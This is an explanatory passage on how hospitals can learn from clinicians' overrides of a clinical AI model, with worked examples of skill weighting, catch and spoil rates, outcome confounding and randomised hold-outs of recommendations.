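The danger is that the model will learn the clinicians' mistakes. Suppose 50 clinicians see a correct recommendation to start a heart-failure drug, and 35 of them override it because they have never prescribed the drug. A model that treats every response equally would learn to stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They would give more weight to skilled clinicians:

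weight = β₀ + β₁ × κ

where κ is a clinician's estimated skill in that area, from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers that the developers choose. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, a clinician with a skill of 0.2 has a weight of 0.3, and one with a skill of 0.9 has a weight of 1. If the responses worked like votes, the 35 overrides would count for 10.5 and the 15 acceptances for 15, so the recommendation would survive.

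But the system in this proposal also has to estimate skill, partly by checking how well the model predicts each clinician's choices. A clinician who is right to disagree with the model could therefore look unskilled, and her overrides would count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would check the trained model against patients' outcomes. They also warn that skilled clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weights would then strengthen.

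A mistake is harder to notice when it makes the model stop giving a recommendation. Nobody can then accept or override that recommendation, so the hospital never gets the data that might have corrected the mistake. Suppose clinicians at one organisation refer too few patients to cardiologists, and the model learns from them to suggest fewer referrals. Overrides become rare, which looks like success, but the patients who needed a cardiologist get worse. Singh and colleagues recommend that hospitals check which recommendations the system has stopped making and occasionally test them again.

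It is safer to have reviewers decide whether each logged override was right before it changes the model. Reviewers should see the two answers without knowing which one came from the model. The scorers in Everett's trial did not know whether a physician or GPT-4 had written an answer, and their scores agreed closely (a coefficient of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers should also judge first from what the clinician knew at the time, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

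### Estimating the two rates from 500 overrides

Suppose a model suggested a diagnosis for 5,000 emergency patients, and physicians overrode it 500 times. Reviewers use later tests to establish each patient's diagnosis and find that 160 overrides corrected an error by the model, while 280 replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. In the other 60, both the model and the physician were wrong.

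To estimate the catch rate, reviewers need a random sample of the 4,500 recommendations that physicians followed, as well as the 500 overrides. The share of overrides that were right, 160 out of 500 or 32%, isn't the catch rate because it ignores the wrong recommendations that physicians followed. Suppose reviewers check 450 of the followed recommendations and find that 27, or 6%, were wrong. At that rate, about 270 errors got through among all 4,500.

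| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden, final diagnosis right | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Overridden, final diagnosis wrong | 280 | 60 | 340 |
| Followed (estimated from the sample) | 4,230 | 270 | 4,500 |
| Total | 4,510 | 490 | 5,000 |

The physicians corrected 160 of the model's 490 errors, a catch rate of 33%, and replaced 280 of its 4,510 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, a spoil rate of 6.2%. Their overrides added 120 more errors than they removed, which lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 87.8%.

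This net loss can be calculated from the override log alone, because following a recommendation leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Physicians corrected 160 errors and added 280, a net increase of 120 errors in 5,000 recommendations. But the log isn't enough to measure how good they are at noticing errors, which also depends on how many of the followed recommendations were wrong. The same 500 overrides would give a catch rate of 60% if 1% of the followed recommendations were wrong, and 24% if 10% were.

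The sample size also limits how precisely the catch rate can be estimated. With 27 errors in 450 followed recommendations, the true share of errors among such recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 8.2%. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 41%, while the spoil rate stays close to 6%.

Dangerous errors are much harder to count. If one in 1,000 of the recommendations that clinicians followed contained a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 450 would probably include none. Reviewers could check a larger share of cases from high-risk groups, such as patients who return to the hospital within a week, and then adjust the totals for the oversampling.

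### What would have happened otherwise

A later test can often show whether the clinician or the model was right about a diagnosis, but this is much harder to establish when the decision changes what happens to the patient. Suppose a model recommends discharge on day 5, but the physician keeps the patient until day 7, and he isn't readmitted. Her caution may have prevented a readmission, or he may have spent two unnecessary days in hospital, and the record would look the same in both cases.

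Physicians tend to keep the patients they are worried about in the hospital, so a higher readmission rate among overridden patients than among other patients wouldn't show that the extra days did harm.

Singh and colleagues insist that anyone who learns from outcomes should use statistical methods such as matching, which compares overridden patients with similar patients whose physicians followed the recommendation. These methods can adjust only for differences in the record, so they are least reliable for the best overrides, which depend on contextual knowledge that the record often lacks. For example, a physician who keeps a patient in hospital because his daughter can't look after him until Thursday will appear in the data to have had no reason.

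Records can also miss errors because clinicians don't test every patient. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and orders no further scan, nobody may find out whether the flag was right. MASAI avoided much of this problem by counting cancers in both groups for two years after screening, including among women whose mammograms had seemed clear.

### Hiding some recommendations at random

A hospital can get part of the missing comparison from a randomised hold-out. The model runs for every patient, but for a randomly chosen few, the system stores the model's recommendation without showing it to the physician. The hospital can then see how well physicians decide on their own when the model is right and when it is wrong.

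Suppose the hospital in the example above hides the recommendation for some patients and finds these results.

| Share of final diagnoses that were right | Physicians saw the recommendation | Physicians did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 93.8% | 80% |
| Model wrong | 32.7% | 50% |
| All patients | 87.8% | 77.1% |

The hospital knew from the log that physicians corrected only a third of the model's errors. The hold-out shows that without the model they would have been right in half of all the cases where it was wrong, so its recommendation seems to have misled them in 17 of every 100 such cases. In another 50, they would have been wrong anyway. The hold-out also shows that the model helps overall, by nearly 11 points, even though physicians would do slightly better by always following it.

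These estimates need many patients. If the hospital held back 500 recommendations, only about 49 would be wrong, and the 50% figure would be uncertain by about 14 points either way.

Withholding the model's recommendations for a random group of patients also helps when nobody can tell which individual decisions were right. For discharge decisions, the hospital can compare the average length of stay and readmission rate of all patients in each group, whether or not their physicians followed the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, including ones nobody recorded. The comparison measures the effect of showing recommendations, but not whether a particular override was correct.

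Physicians may carry over what they learn from the model to patients whose recommendations are hidden. Randomising whole wards would reduce this problem, but it would need more patients. Physicians who have relied on the model for years may also do worse without it than they once did, and only a comparison with physicians who had never used it could measure this. The hospital also needs to justify withholding a recommendation that might help a patient. This is easiest when the model is new and the hospital doesn't yet know whether it helps, so the best time to start a hold-out is the day the model is introduced.
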